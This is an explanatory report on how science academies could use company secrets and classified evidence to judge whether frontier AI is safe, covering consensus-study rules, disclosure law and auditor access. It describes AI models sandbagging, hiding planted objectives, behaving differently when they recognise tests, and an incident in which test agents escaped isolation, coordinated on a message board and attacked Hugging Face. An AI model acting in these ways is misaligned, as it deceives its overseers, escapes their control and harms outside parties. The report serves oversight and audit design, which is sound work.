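# How science academies can use company secrets and classified evidence in judging whether frontier AI is safe

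## What an academy ruling is, and what is secret about frontier AI

A national science academy is a learned society that elects its members for their research and advises its country's government on scientific questions. The best-documented one is the US National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863 as a private, non-profit society, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *The National Academy of Sciences (NAS)*. It now works with sister academies of engineering and medicine as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine (below, the Academies). The Academies have no regulatory power to license or forbid a product, and a government can usually ignore advice it dislikes.

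The National Academies' most formal kind of advice is the consensus study, in which an appointed expert committee answers a set question, agrees on its findings and submits the draft to independent review. The sponsor, which is the agency or other body that pays for the study, often holds the evidence the committee needs. The finished report represents the position of the National Academies, as the front matter of their *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) makes clear.

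Some of these studies judge the safety of a technical system. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, a committee report from November 2026, examined the January 2025 midair collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington. It found that the Federal Aviation Administration and the US Army had failed to identify and address long-standing weaknesses in how they controlled hazards there, and that some of those hazards remain. In this report, a ruling is a committee's published finding on whether a frontier AI system, or a plan to build one, is safe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The airport committee could work backwards from an accident, but a committee ruling on a plan has to judge something that has not happened yet, and companies and governments keep much of the evidence secret.

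### Who would ask for a ruling

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it. The signatories include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute has counted more than 70,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

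Anyone who had to apply that sentence would soon be arguing about its wording. The preamble to the Statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The organiser's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead, and a system could meet that definition well before it met the preamble's. In the press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. If he is right, somebody must one day decide whether the measures are adequate, and the Statement does not specify who.

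An academy is one candidate for judging whether frontier AI is safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues start from the Statement's condition and propose a treaty under an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would have a new US federal regulator review advanced models and would require companies to give it access to their systems, staff and facilities, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so no scientific consensus could lift the ban. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission like those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of September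 11. Without waiting for the commission, she would also require embedded independent reviewers, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with continuing access.

The argument for using an academy is that it already has a routine for getting experts who disagree to agree on a text, and for keeping the sponsor out while they do it. One argument against is that a small committee can reach consensus while the wider field stays split, and the Statement calls for broad consensus. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, the Academies also decline projects that lack a sufficient evidence base and avoid those that would require them to make value judgements. A sponsor who wants a ruling would therefore do well to ask "What does the evidence show about this model's ability to evade its operators, and how sure can anyone be?", which requires much less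 of a value judgement than "How safe is safe enough?"

There is some flexibility on both points. The National Academies' current review guidelines allow a committee to reach conclusions that rest mainly on value judgements if it says so and gives adequate reasons. The 1863 charter leaves little room for refusal. Under the text that the National Academy of Sciences publishes, the Academy "shall, whenever called upon by any department of the Government", investigate and report on any subject of science. So far the requests have been narrower. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists studies of AI in research, work, biotechnology and cybersecurity, none of which sets out to pass or fail a particular frontier model.

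### How a consensus study runs

At the start of a study, staff and board members work with the sponsor to draw up a statement of task, which sets the scope, duration and cost. An executive committee of the governing board then approves it, changes it or turns the study down. After that, the sponsor has no control over how the study runs, according to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, an older account that is still the fullest. But under the Academies' current principles, every sponsor must agree to any substantive change to a project under way. This hardly matters in most fields, but an AI developer may replace the model under study before the committee has finished, and the committee might then need its sponsor's agreement to move on to the successor.

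Next, staff collect names widely for the committee. The president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list, and the public has 20 calendar days to comment on it, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Members serve unpaid and as individuals. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) bars anyone whose finances the outcome could affect directly and predictably. That rules out current employees and paid advisers of an affected company, and people who hold $15,000 or more of its shares. The Academies can make an exception only when no other qualified person without a conflict is available, and they must then disclose the conflict.

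This rule excludes many of the best-informed candidates from a study of frontier AI, because the people who know a model best mostly work for the firm that built it. Past employment within the last five years only has to be disclosed, so an engineer who had left a developer and sold her shares could serve. Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone either, as long as the person is open to changing them. A signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence could presumably join the committee, though the Academies would probably want the signature on record and another member who holds the opposite view.

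The committee then gathers evidence by holding meetings that are normally open to the public, taking written submissions, reading the literature and making its own inquiries. Anyone can request a list and copies of what outsiders submitted. The committee deliberates and drafts in private, but the public gets brief summaries of those meetings with the names of the members present. A member who cannot accept the majority's findings has the right to publish a dissent. Readers accept private deliberation because they can check the conclusions against the public evidence, which they cannot do when the evidence is secret.

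When the members are satisfied with their draft, it goes to outside reviewers whose names the committee does not know. The reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments hold up, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. The committee must respond to their comments but can reject them, and one or two other outsiders, acting as monitors, decide whether its responses are good enough. Until that process ends, the Academies may not show the report or disclose its findings to the sponsor or the public. The Academies publish the reviewers' names with the report but keep their comments confidential permanently.

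The Academies send the finished report to the sponsor and publish it without letting the sponsor suggest changes. If a study uses secrets, their owner will normally want a security review before release to check what the text may reveal. This review can lead to redaction (the removal of protected passages). Such removals are hard to reconcile with the Academies' rule that nobody may alter a report after sign-off except for minor editorial corrections.

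### Four kinds of evidence the public cannot see

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, which determine how the model behaves. Scher and colleagues put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. The developer holds the model's internals, which are the weights, the architecture (the design of the network) and the activations (the values the network computes as it runs). Evaluators grade their access by how much of the internals they can see. With black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, roughly as a customer does. With grey-box access they also see some internal signals, and with white-box access they see the weights and all the activations.

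Developers guard a model's weights because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without having paid to train it, and can train away its safeguards. Some developers publish their weights anyway. A committee ruling on one of those models would not have to negotiate for access to the weights, though it might still know little about how the developer made the model.

That depends on the training data, the text, images and other material from which the model learned. The developer holds this too, some of it under licence from publishers and data vendors. Rivals would like to see it, as would copyright holders considering lawsuits. It can also contain personal information. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a California law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but that draft federal legislation would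 override it. A committee cannot tell from a summary whether the questions in a safety test were already in the training set. Even the amount of computing used in training is often unknown. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some of the models they charted, because too little data was public.

Internal evaluations are tests that developers run on their own models, including unreleased ones. Companies publish selected results, usually in a document that accompanies a launch, and keep the rest private. Some of their reasons are commercial, since the results reveal what the next product can do, and a bad result can embarrass the company or expose it to liability. Other reasons have more to do with safety. A full record of how a model helped a tester towards a weapon is itself dangerous, and a published test loses its value once later models have trained on the questions.

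Intelligence assessments belong to governments and might cover how far a foreign laboratory has got, whether anyone has stolen a company's weights, or which hostile groups are trying to misuse a model. Agencies withhold them mainly to protect the people and technical methods that produced them. These assessments can matter to judging safety because a plan to build superintelligence safely could depend on whether a rival is building it too. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would rely partly on intelligence agencies to find AI chips that states had not declared.

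### Proprietary and classified

Companies' secrets and governments' secrets differ in law, and the difference shapes everything a committee can do with them.

Proprietary information is whatever a company decides to keep from its rivals. To qualify for trade-secret protection, the information must be valuable because others do not know it, and the company must take reasonable steps to guard it. A court examines those steps only if there is a dispute. Sharing a secret under a non-disclosure agreement counts as guarding it, so a company can let a committee see its test results, or even its weights, without giving up its claim. It can also bargain over each sentence the committee wants to print. A committee member who broke the agreement could be sued for damages, and deliberate theft of a trade secret is a crime. Once the information is public, the company cannot make it secret again.

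Classified information is information that a government restricts by law on national security grounds. An authorised official decides what to classify, under rules that in the United States come mostly from presidential orders. To see a classified item, a committee member needs a security clearance, which is the government's decision that the person is eligible for access, and a need to know that particular item. A member who discloses it without authorisation can lose the clearance and be prosecuted and imprisoned. Only the agency that classified a document, or a higher authority, can approve its release, so the person holding it cannot do so, however harmless it may look.

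A company can agree to publish its own secrets, but a cleared scientist or a friendly official cannot do the same with classified evidence. The company may still owe confidentiality to the firms that licensed data to it, and the government can intervene. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Trump administration imposed export controls that month that forced Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to withdraw public access to two of its models. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to review the matter again. Company secrecy and classification can also apply to the same test result. An executive order that month directed agencies to develop classified benchmarks for frontier models, and a company may not be free to publish its own model's score on them.

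### Section 15 of the Federal Advisory Committee Act

American law has a provision for this problem, though Congress did not write it with AI in mind. The Federal Advisory Committee Act governs the outside committees that advise federal agencies. Committees created by the National Academy of Sciences fall outside the Act's general definition of an advisory committee and have had their own section since December 1997 (Department of Commerce, 2024). People in the field call it Section 15, but since a renumbering in 2022 it has officially been section 1014 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*.

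Under the section, a federal agency may use advice from an Academy committee that worked under an agreement with an agency only if the committee was free of "any actual management or control" by the government and the Academy met a set of duties on openness. Only some of these duties have an exception for protected matter.

| What the Academy must do | Exception for protected matter? |
|---|---|
| Publish members' names and short biographies, and let the public comment | No |
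| Keep relevant conflicts of interest off the committee, or disclose those it judges unavoidable | No |
| Open data-gathering meetings to the public, and make outsiders' written submissions available | Yes |
| Publish a brief summary of each closed meeting | Yes |
| Publish the final report | Yes, but it must then publish an abbreviated version |
| Name the principal outside reviewers after publication | No |

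The section takes its exceptions from section 552(b) of the same title, which lists the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which anyone can request federal records. Two of the exemptions matter most here. One covers information properly classified in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, and the other covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person, which in this law includes a company. Together they cover nearly all the non-public information that a ruling on frontier AI would need.

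The Academy determines whether a meeting or a report would disclose such matter. It has real discretion over company secrets, limited by whatever agreement the committee signed to get the material, but for classified matter someone else has already made the decision. The section sets no minimum length for the abbreviated version, which could be most of the report or a few pages, and does not require the Academy to describe what it left out. The section is far stricter about identifying the people involved. The public must learn who sat on the committee and, once the report is out, who reviewed it, however secret the evidence.

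The law regulates how the Academies handle secrets but gives a committee no right to see a company's or an agency's files, so the Academies have to ask for them. The law also leaves unclear when control over evidence becomes control over the committee. An agency that decided, document by document, what the members could read would have a good deal of influence over their findings, even if it did not manage the committee.

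Academies in other countries work under different rules. The InterAcademy Partnership, the worldwide network to which many of them belong, decided against rigid conflict-of-interest standards for its own study panels. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* explains that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that a panel may need their knowledge. A panel under that policy might include an AI company's engineer whom the American rules would normally exclude.

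## Deciding which secret evidence the ruling needs

A committee does better to start by drafting the sentences it might publish, then work out what would show each one to be false and find out who has that information. If it asked for everything a developer or an agency holds, it would spend most of its study negotiating, and it could not publish the secrets it received.

The National Academies have given similar advice about ordinary software. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), from the National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm, called for a "dependability case", an explicit argument that ties each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The report put the burden of proof on the developer and suggested that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth as much as building it. That ratio suits an academy, whose members are unpaid and have other jobs.

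The National Research Council committee also warned that testing alone will rarely establish very high dependability, so developers must add analysis of how the system works. An analyst can sometimes infer how a whole piece of ordinary software will behave by studying a small part of it. Nobody can yet do that with the weights of a frontier model, so most of the evidence about these models comes from tests.

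A ruling on a frontier model is likely to rest on some combination of four claims: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards hold, that it does not pursue aims its makers did not intend, and that the next, more capable model will also be safe. A committee may not need all four. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it matters much less whether users can get around its refusals.

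### What an evaluator can ask for

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box describe only how much of the model an evaluator can see. A committee also needs documents and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels that combine model access, documents and time. They wanted to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Each level includes everything in the one above it in the table.

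| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; a version that does not refuse; the model's written reasoning; filters off on request | Topics left out of the training data and risky ones left in; the standing instructions given to the model; assertions about internal evaluations; a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
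| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the odds the model gives each next word; responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of internal evaluations; non-public settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | All activations; further training with any objective the evaluator chooses; direct access to the filters | A breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, where the decision to release depends on the result |

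Charnock and colleagues think companies could grant AL2 now. They treat AL3 as experimental, since they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. AL3 does not require the company to hand over the model's weights, because evaluators can work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The levels are based on information that was public in January 2026, and companies may have granted more access in private.

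Practice fell well short of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its internals, or even basic documentation of how the company trained and deployed it. Companies that did share written reasoning sometimes supplied a few fixed examples instead of the reasoning behind each answer. Several of the paper's many authors work for evaluators and drew partly on their own experience, so they had good information but also a stake in the matter. Some companies have since announced plans for embedded evaluators, so some of the paper's findings, which date from January, may be out of date.

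Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, but Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. A committee that negotiates for "black-box access" could get less than it expected, so its request should list each item it needs.

### The model lacks a dangerous ability

One clear success in a public test can prove that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. The version on sale usually refuses dangerous requests, and filters around it block others, so a tester who fails learns about the safeguards and hardly anything about the model. Even without safeguards, as Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst harm an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on what the system could do.

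To get closer to the model's real limits, evaluators need a version that does not refuse requests, with its filters off (AL1), and permission to train it further on relevant examples (AL2). They also need the company's internal evaluations, which show how hard its own testers tried and whether their results conflict. At AL1 the company may provide only an assurance about these results. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI once attested to METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A committee relying on such an attestation would be taking the company's word on the point it had to judge. Training data can show how much hazardous material the model learned from and how much got past the developer's filters, but Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed that much.

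A model may also score below its real ability, a behaviour called sandbagging. The cause could be the model's own strategy, clumsy training or a developer's deceit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch it. One team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt, while the other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team, which did not know which was which, had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations for signs of deception. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

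Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. That hardly matters for this claim, because a committee that wants to know what a model can do needs the score after the demonstration and doesn't need to know whether the model was holding back before.

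But the demonstration had to come from the same test, because training on examples from other tests did not work. So for a test of weapons knowledge, somebody would have to supply a correct answer to a dangerous question, and that answer may be classified. Taylor and colleagues add that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms of its own accord, and that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate.

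A committee can support the claim that specialists with a stated level of access and number of hours could not get the model to do a particular thing by a particular date. No evidence available today can show that nobody will find a better way to draw out that ability next year.

### Its safeguards hold

Safeguards include the model's trained refusals, filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitoring of users. Anyone can attack a public product, and a successful attack shows that the safeguards failed in that case. A failed attack is weaker evidence. Brundage and colleagues compare this to penetration testing, where the experts a company hires to break into its own systems may fail even though a real state-backed attack would succeed. Outside testing is also poor at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour.

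Company records help evaluators test more precisely. If they know the filters' thresholds and error rates, they can target the cases a filter is most likely to miss, and with a list of known breaches they can check whether the company's repairs worked. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared such material with the British and American government testing institutes, including several versions of their safety classifiers, design details, documented vulnerabilities and scores.

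The claim also depends on who holds the weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filters, which run outside it. A ruling that the safeguards hold therefore assumes that the weights are secure. To check that, a committee needs the company's security records and, ideally, intelligence on who has tried to steal the weights, because an intelligence agency could well know more about such attempts than the company does.

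Safeguards also change, and companies often update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The committee needs a log of changes since the test and some assurance that the public uses the version it tested. Even with all this evidence, nobody can show that the safeguards will withstand an attack that no one has invented yet.

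### It does not pursue aims its makers did not intend

Training may lead a model to pursue something other than what its developer meant to reward. A chatbot trained to satisfy users might flatter them, and a more capable system might get around its operators' restrictions to finish a task. Public evidence, such as user complaints and incident reports, can reveal bad conduct, but good conduct is harder to interpret because a model with the right aims and one that conceals the wrong ones may behave identically in public.

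Some of the evidence that secret material can help auditors comes from an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in 2025. They gave teams different degrees of access to a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho's *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so a committee cannot tell from this comparison which of the two to request. The game also included no harmless models, which Taylor and colleagues later used as decoys, so it did not measure how often an auditor with deep access would wrongly accuse one.

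Later experiments have been less favourable to white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of an open-weight model. They gave each version one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained it further not to confess the behaviour. An AI investigator examined each version and submitted ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which was black-box. That tool used a second AI to write many varied passages of raw text for the model to continue, outside the usual chat format.

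Tools that read or altered the activations did less well. On one group of relatively easy-to-audit models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on sample conversations they made almost no difference, and a technique meant to push the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3% overall. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is one of Anthropic's smaller models and sometimes failed to use good evidence that a tool had found, so human specialists might have used the tools better.

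*How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted clinical biases and found similarly mixed results. Three white-box methods all helped uncover racial biases, but one of them, steering (altering the activations as the model runs), lowered the recovery score for age biases by 0.21.

A committee should therefore ask for control over the raw text the model receives, as well as access to its internals. Ordinary chat does not offer this control. It reveals much less about the model's design than activations do, yet none of the three access levels explicitly includes it. Training records would also help, because they show what the developer rewarded.

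In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the right answer. Nobody knows how well the same tools would find an aim that arose by accident in a frontier model. If an audit finds no hidden aim, the committee can report how thorough the search was but cannot conclude that none exists.

### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose the committee wants to write that the model commits an unauthorised act in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. A run is one task carried out from start to finish, and an unauthorised act is anything the operator did not allow, such as opening a file it had told the model to leave alone.

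If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*np*</sup> when *p* is small. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the committee needs that chance to be at most 5% when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, so the committee needs about 3/*p*, or 30,000, clean runs. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial records no cases of a suspected side effect.

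Completing 30,000 runs in 20 business days requires an average of 1,500 a day. Brundage and colleagues list very low limits on query rates among the obstacles evaluators face, along with models that change mid-test. Strictly, the count of runs has to restart when the model changes.

A single unauthorised act would raise the requirement to about 47,000 runs. A model whose true rate was 1 in 30,000, a third of the rate the claim allows, would still produce at least one such act in about 63% of tests of the original length. The standard is not especially demanding, since a model that did a million runs a day at just under the permitted rate would commit nearly 100 unauthorised acts daily.

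The calculation also assumes that the evaluators notice every unauthorised act. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection was. If the committee's monitoring catches only half the unauthorised acts, 30,000 runs with none detected support a limit of 1 in 5,000 instead.

The calculation suffers more if a model behaves differently when tested. Taylor and colleagues note that frontier models can already show awareness that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 3,000 of the 30,000 runs provide evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and they support a limit of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the runs provide no evidence of how it behaves in real use, and another 30,000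 would not help.

Internal evidence could show how serious the problem is. The model may write in its reasoning that a task looks artificial, and its activations may show signs of this even when the text does not. Full transcripts would let the committee check for this in the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues cite the evaluator Apollo Research, which raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

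Logs of ordinary use would help most, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. However, they contain customers' private data, and nobody has checked most of them for unauthorised acts. None of these sources is conclusive. A model may not write down what affects its behaviour, and the activation readings in Taylor and colleagues' game set off false alarms. The committee could still publish a defensible finding that it observed no unauthorised act in 30,000 test runs, along with the share of those runs that showed signs that the model recognised the test.

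### Where more access stops helping

Companies resist opening up a model's internals, so a committee should know how much each further level of access would help it. Goyal and colleagues measured this by varying how much of the model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the size of the probe, the small neural network that did the auditing. They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

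In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers (programs that sort inputs into two classes). Seeing inside the classifiers reduced the error in the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was moderately large. This makes sense because the gap depends on the outputs, which any auditor can see.

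Access mattered far more when the task was to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors were scored on the chance that they would rank a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In tests on another 1,500 small classifiers, auditors who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Seeing the network's hidden layers, which are stages of its calculation, added a further 0.06 for the layer nearest the output, almost nothing for the middle one and 0.05 for the one nearest the input. The total is only about 0.7, so even an auditor who sees everything could miss many substitutions. Brundage and colleagues also judge that an audit able to rule out serious deception by the company is not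 yet feasible.

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved the score by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer improved it by 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90. Combining the layer with the 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98. AL2 access includes log-probabilities, the odds a model gives each next word, but only AL3 includes activations from the hidden layers. These results suggest that a committee could negotiate a compromise of AL2 plus a single layer, which would expose much less of the model than full AL3 access would.

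The probes did badly on unfamiliar lies. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new types. In one setting, where a model under pressure changes its usual answer, they performed close to chance, and access to hidden layers made them slightly worse than log-probabilities alone. Adding transcripts often made them worse too. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned features specific to the original lies, which came from models instructed to deceive.

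These results are at best a rough guide to frontier models. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, the lies came from a benchmark, and a better auditing method might learn more from the same access. The experiments gave auditors activations at most, without the weights or training data that the successful team in the 2025 game had, so they do not contradict that team's success.

### The next, more capable model will also be safe

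The Statement on Superintelligence depends on this claim, but a committee cannot test a model that does not exist. Public scores show how quickly abilities have been growing, but not which ability will come next or whether existing safeguards will cover it.

A developer has better evidence than the public, but it is still indirect. Versions saved during the current model's training show when its abilities appeared and whether they came gradually or in jumps. If the company wrote down what it expected of earlier models before training them, the committee can compare those forecasts with the results, and a poor record would count heavily against a confident plan. The committee would also want to see how the company intends to change its training methods.

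A change in training method can stop an audit from working. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the best-performing tool, which used text continuation, succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents. Its gains were modest on models trained on sample conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger training against confessing. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors who saw only a model's replies scored 0.78 on one language model and 0.91 on another. A company could pass an audit one year and train a model the next year on which the same audit does not work, without anyone intending it.

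On present evidence, a committee cannot support the claim as it stands. It can judge a conditional version about the developer's plan. This means assessing whether the developer will run specified tests at specified points, whether those tests could detect the dangers in question, and whether someone has the authority and the incentive to stop if the model fails. The evidence for this is mostly organisational, such as internal policies, records of past decisions to delay a release, and interviews with staff.

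Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A ruling on a developer's plan could do the same. For example, it could expire if the developer changes its training method, or if intelligence shows that a rival is close enough to tempt the developer to skip a test.

### Who holds the evidence

| Claim | Evidence needed | Holder |
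|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A version without refusals or filters, and permission to train it further; full reports of internal evaluations; the amount of hazardous material in the training data | Developer |
| | Correct answers to dangerous test questions | Specialist laboratories; government, where the answers are classified |
| Its safeguards hold | Filter thresholds and error rates; known breaches; a log of changes; security records for the weights | Developer |
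| | Intelligence on attempts to steal the weights | Intelligence agencies |
| It does not pursue unintended aims | Control over raw text input; written reasoning; activations from at least one layer; training data and records of what the developer rewarded; logs of ordinary use | Developer |
| The next model will also be safe | Saved versions from training; past forecasts and their results; training plans; rules on who can stop a release | Developer |
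| | Assessments of rival programmes | Intelligence agencies |

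## Getting access to what companies hold

An academy has no legal right to developers' evidence, so a committee has to ask the developer for access or work with a body that has the power to demand it.

Nearly all outside scrutiny of frontier models has depended on the company's consent. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4 (2023). METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and shared much non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

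A company that has agreed to help will also explain its files, many of which a committee would struggle to interpret alone. But it can refuse a question, narrow the scope of the review or decline to invite the same people back. A company under legal orders can't refuse outright, but it may hand over only what the order names. An academy would usually do better to ask first, particularly as existing legal powers were written for regulators and courts.

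### Visits, connections and copies

A committee that visits the company can read files on the company's own machines and question the staff who made them. Because no files leave the company, it may show the committee more than it would send. But a few days on site may not be long enough to discover what is missing.

A secured remote connection lets members work over several weeks. It suits model testing because the weights can stay on the developer's servers. But the company may be able to see what the evaluator types. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluation has to protect both sides, because evaluators have secrets too, such as the test questions they hold back. The access agreement should therefore limit who can read the logs and set a date for deleting them.

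Copies work well for documents such as internal test reports, safety policies and records of release decisions. Members can compare them closely, and the academy's outside reviewers can check the same text later. But the academy has to store the copies securely and destroy or return them when the study ends.

An academy would rarely want a copy of a model's weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights and five levels of security against theft. They doubted that developers could reach the top level, meant to withstand the most capable states, without years of work and help from national security agencies. An academy is unlikely to protect weights better than a company whose business depends on them. It would also need expensive hardware to run the model, and it would come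 under suspicion if the weights leaked.

A committee might still want the weights if it suspected that the interface was running a different model from the one it had asked to test. A simpler precaution is to have the company compute a hash of the weights file at the start and end of testing. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does, so matching hashes would show that the file had stayed the same. Somebody would still have to check on the company's premises that the interface was running that file.

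### Toyota's source code

An academy can also rely on another body's access. The National Research Council did this after drivers complained that Toyota cars had sped up on their own. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked NASA's engineers to examine the electronic throttle and the Research Council to study vehicle electronics more broadly.

NASA's team analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's software. In 2011 it reported finding no electronic flaw that could open the throttle wide enough to explain the dangerous incidents, but warned that the lack of proof did not rule one out. The public version of its report had passages blacked out to protect Toyota's confidential information. The Research Council's committee did not repeat the examination. Its 2012 report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, cited NASA's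 work and the regulator's own investigations in finding that the regulator had been right to close its inquiry into the throttle.

In a later lawsuit, other experts had longer to study the code. Michael Barr, a software specialist who testified against Toyota in an Oklahoma court in 2013, said his team had found defects that could cause unintended acceleration. He also said NASA had wrongly believed that the main processor's memory in one model had built-in error protection. Barr was a paid witness and Toyota rejected his conclusions, but the jury found against the company.

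Barr's testimony does not show that the Research Council's finding was wrong, because that finding was about the regulator's decision. But a committee that relies on another team's access also takes on that team's mistakes about what the company told it. A committee that relies on such access to judge AI should ask which facts the first team checked and which it accepted from the developer, and then ask the developer for proof of any accepted facts that its own finding depends on.

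### Six days inside OpenAI

The best account of what outsiders can learn inside an AI company is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined a hack by AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software vulnerabilities, when some of the agents got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had created. About 700 of them joined the attack.

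METR had already set out what a full investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, its list included whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

The inquiry at OpenAI was one of the narrower kind. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free credits for its models. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with the company:

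1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only in testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
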